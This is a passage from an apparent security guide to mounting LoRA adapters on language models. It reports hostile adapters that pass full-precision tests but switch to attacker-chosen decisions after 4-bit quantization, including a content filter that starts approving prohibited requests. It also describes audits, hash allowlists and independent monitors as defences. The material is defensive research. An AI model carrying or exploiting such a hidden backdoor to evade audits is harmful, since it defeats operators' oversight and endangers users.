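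They tested three adapters: one that checked whether content was safe, one that judged the sentiment of financial text, and one that chose which software function to call. The table gives the share of targeted inputs that produced the attacker's decision.

| Task | Clean adapter, full precision | Hostile adapter, full precision | Hostile adapter, five kinds of 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | 7% | 7% | 48–94% |
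| Financial sentiment | 0% | 1% | 94–100% |
| Function choice | 0% | 0% | 88–98% |

A full-precision test of these hostile adapters would have found almost nothing. Their norms and stable ranks were also nearly identical to those of the clean adapters, so detectors based on those measures would probably have missed them too. With an 8-bit base, which is closer to full precision, the attack succeeded only 12% to 16% of the time. Merging the adapters before 4-bit quantization only lowered the average success rates to between 43% and 63%.

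As a defence, Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a paired audit, which tests the adapter with the same prompts on the full-precision base and on the quantized one. The audit groups the prompts by their correct answer and rejects the adapter if quantization adds too many errors in any group. Across 100 batches of prompts for each task and kind of quantization, it rejected the hostile adapter at least 99% of the time and the clean one at most 4%.

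These rates come from repeated tests of only three hostile and three clean adapters, so they don't show how often the audit would reject other clean adapters. The audit also has to include the kind of input the attacker targeted. If a content-safety adapter fails only on questions about controlled drugs, prompts about fraud won't reveal the failure.

If a rejected adapter is too useful to give up, further training may repair it. Training the hostile adapters on the quantized base, with up to 256 trusted examples per task, reduced the attack's average success rate to 6% or less. Halving the adapters' strength was less reliable. On financial sentiment, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time, and the score on ordinary inputs fell by 22 points.

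### Rules for mounting adapters

The safest default is to refuse every adapter that isn't on an approved list. The list should identify each adapter by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, rather than by filename, because somebody can replace a file and keep its name. It is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash. Ordinary checksums catch accidental changes but may not catch deliberate ones.

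The hash should cover the adapter's settings as well as its matrices, because changing α alters the delta's strength even if A and B stay the same. The operator should also reject files that contain fully trained layers unless it intended to allow them, since the stated rank doesn't limit the changes to those layers.

Each approval should apply to one version of the base model, identified by its own hash. Adding the same delta to different weights can produce different behaviour, even if the new base has the same name and layout. When the operator updates the base, adapters should have to pass their tests again before they are approved for the new version. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the operator tested, so the operator still depends on the test to catch bad behaviour.

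Approval should also specify the numerical format, the system prompt, and any other adapters that will be mounted at the same time. An operator with 20 adapters can test each one separately, but there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations in all, which few operators could test. Mounting one customer adapter at a time, together with the operator's own safeguard adapter if it has one, is simpler because it leaves 20 combinations to test. If customers need a particular pair, the operator can test and approve it as a separate entry. The server should also fix each adapter's strength, because an adapter that is safe at normal strength may be unsafe when that strength is doubled.

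Limiting adapters to a low rank may help slightly. In Lelle's experiments, the same poisoned training data produced a backdoor that worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16, while accuracy on the adapter's intended task barely differed. But a determined attacker could probably compensate for a lower rank.

An approved list of adapters doesn't help if people can bypass it while the server is running. Anyone who can load adapters on the server can change the model's behaviour, so permission to send prompts should not include permission to load adapters. The loader should accept only files from storage that the operator controls, and should check each file's hash immediately before loading it. Customers should be able to select only the adapters approved for them. The server should record which adapter and base produced each answer, so that the operator can trace a problem and quickly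 detach the right adapter.

These controls cover different stages, and none replaces the others. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found in its experiments that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another. A base model hardened before release may still need protection from a hostile adapter mounted later.

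The last control is a check that a customer's adapter can't weaken. A separate model can read each request and its answer, and block the dangerous ones. The operator could also send the request to the bare base model and block it if that model refuses. This adds cost and delay, and it doesn't correct the base model's own mistakes.

Suppose an adapted model answers 20% of dangerous requests and the separate check misses 10% of dangerous exchanges. If their failures are independent, 2% of dangerous requests get through. If the same unusual wording makes both fail, up to 10% could get through. The operator should therefore measure how often both fail on the same request instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

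The separate check should not depend on an unscreened adapter. One of Li, Zhu and colleagues' hostile adapters was a content filter that began to approve prohibited requests after quantization. For models that can take actions, checking the output's format isn't enough, because the hostile function-calling adapter produced valid calls to the wrong function. Ordinary software should check whether the user has permission for the specific action, and ask for confirmation before anything costly or irreversible, such as a payment or a deletion.
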